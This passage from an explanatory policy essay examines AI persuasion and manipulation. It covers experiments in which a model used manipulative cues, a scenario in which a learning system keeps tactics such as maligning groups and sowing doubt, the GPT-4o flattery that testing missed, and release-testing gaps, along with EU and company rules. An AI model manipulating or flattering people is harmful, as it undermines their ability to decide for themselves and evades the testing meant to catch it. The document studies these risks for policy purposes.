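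Conversation adds another complication, because people can argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Labelling a chatbot as AI could therefore make it more persuasive, at least on questions where little is at stake.

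A system that learns while labelled as an AI will select whatever persuades people despite the label or because of it. People may still have a right to know what they are talking to.

### Testing before release

The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues are among the most thorough published tests of whether a model manipulates people. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read cards that argued for the same side. Afterwards they faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to donate part of a $3 bonus to a non-profit that the researchers had invented.

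The model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, more than three times the rate without such instructions. On public policy, the versions with and without these instructions were about equally effective, and both were more effective than the cards. The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

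These tests measure a fixed policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt about people's surroundings were associated with more. The researchers didn't randomise individual cues, so these links may not be causal. If they are, a system that learned from outcomes would drop the appeals to fear and guilt and keep the other two tactics, and could become more persuasive than the mixture tested.

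Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for new tests after release if a later version of a model has capabilities that have grown enough to undermine the earlier safety judgement. It also tries to allow for extra software that others may build around the model. But a campaign that rewrites its instructions every night, or picks replies with its own reward model, changes how it persuades people without creating a new version of Google's model.

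Repeating the full studies after every change would be impractical, because a system that updates daily would need about 3.7 million participants a year. An operator could instead limit how far the policy drifts from the last version that passed, using the same KL measure as in reinforcement learning. If the drift is at most 0.02 per reply on the same incoming messages, a cue that appeared in 8.8% of replies can't rise above about 15%. Keeping it below 10% requires a limit of about 0.0009. The guarantee fails if the audience starts sending different messages, and it doesn't cover harms that the original test missed, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update.

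### The rules in December 2026

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans marketing or using AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to decide, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The July 2026 amendments added two bans on sexual material and left the wording on manipulation unchanged.

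According to the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, the ban covers systems that learn to manipulate or deceive without anyone intending it, for example because deception improves their performance in reinforcement learning. Research before release is exempt, which would seem to include practice on simulated people, but tests in real-world conditions are not.

Significant harm is the harder condition for optimised persuasion to meet. Suppose a false announcement costs 100,000 donors £10 each. The total loss is £1 million, but no donor has lost much. The Commission considers the number of people affected when it assesses harm, but it also expects the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. A small shift in millions of people's political views raises the same difficulty. For shops, EU consumer law has a lower threshold, because a misleading practice need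 only be likely to affect an average customer's decision.

A second ban covers systems that exploit age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It could apply to the charity's treatment of older people if the harm were serious enough. Loneliness isn't on that list, though exploiting it may fall under the first ban.

Honest persuasion and ordinary advertising remain lawful, but people must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. These duties cover each conversation but don't cover what the system learns from thousands of them.

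The EU also has a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models. The Georgetown University research centre CSET explains that signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and reduce any that are unacceptable. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the mention of manipulation but found the wording too vague to capture the risks to elections. Signatories have since discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A developer could include a learning loop among its scenarios, but the code doesn't bind a campaign that builds such a loop around somebody else's model.

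Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The word "systematically" brings it closer to optimisation across conversations than most rules, but the threshold applies to what a model can do, not to what an operator's system has learned. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

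OpenAI has changed course twice on persuasion. It was one of four tracked risks in the company's first framework, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three and left it out, with the company pointing to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views. TheZvi wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was "definitely not okay with" the removal. Harmful manipulation has since returned as one of four risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, perhaps because the EU code has the same four. A ban on political manipulation can in principle cover a whole campaign, and OpenAI can compare an operator's conversations if they run on its servers, but it would still lack data on their outcomes.

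### The case against broad limits

Optimisation also serves good causes. The chatbot in Kenya and Nigeria used what it learned from its conversations to discourage people from sharing false health claims. If optimisation raised vaccination by one percentage point among a million people, 10,000 more would be protected. Limits on speed, length or contact would hinder that campaign as much as a dishonest one. Measuring outcomes also lets honest operators find out whether a message confuses people or puts them off.

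Limits on political persuasion require somebody to decide what counts as manipulation, and a government could use that power against its critics. Partly for this reason, Schroeder and colleagues prefer rules about fake accounts and coordination to rules about content. They warn that governments could also use badly designed mandates as political weapons.

Rules about behaviour can silence people as well. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of real users. It flags 9,500 fake accounts and 99,900 real ones, so 91% of the flagged accounts belong to real users. Removing flagged accounts automatically would harm ordinary speech far more than checking each one more closely.

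Record-keeping restricts speech less than any of these limits, but it creates a privacy risk. Transcripts that an auditor can search contain people's political opinions, and somebody could steal them or demand access to them. Record-keeping would also burden small groups the most, although they can learn the least from their conversations. A group that holds 50 conversations a day needs more than a year to detect a 1-point difference between two strategies, so a rule could exempt groups of that size and still cover systems that can detect such a difference in an afternoon.
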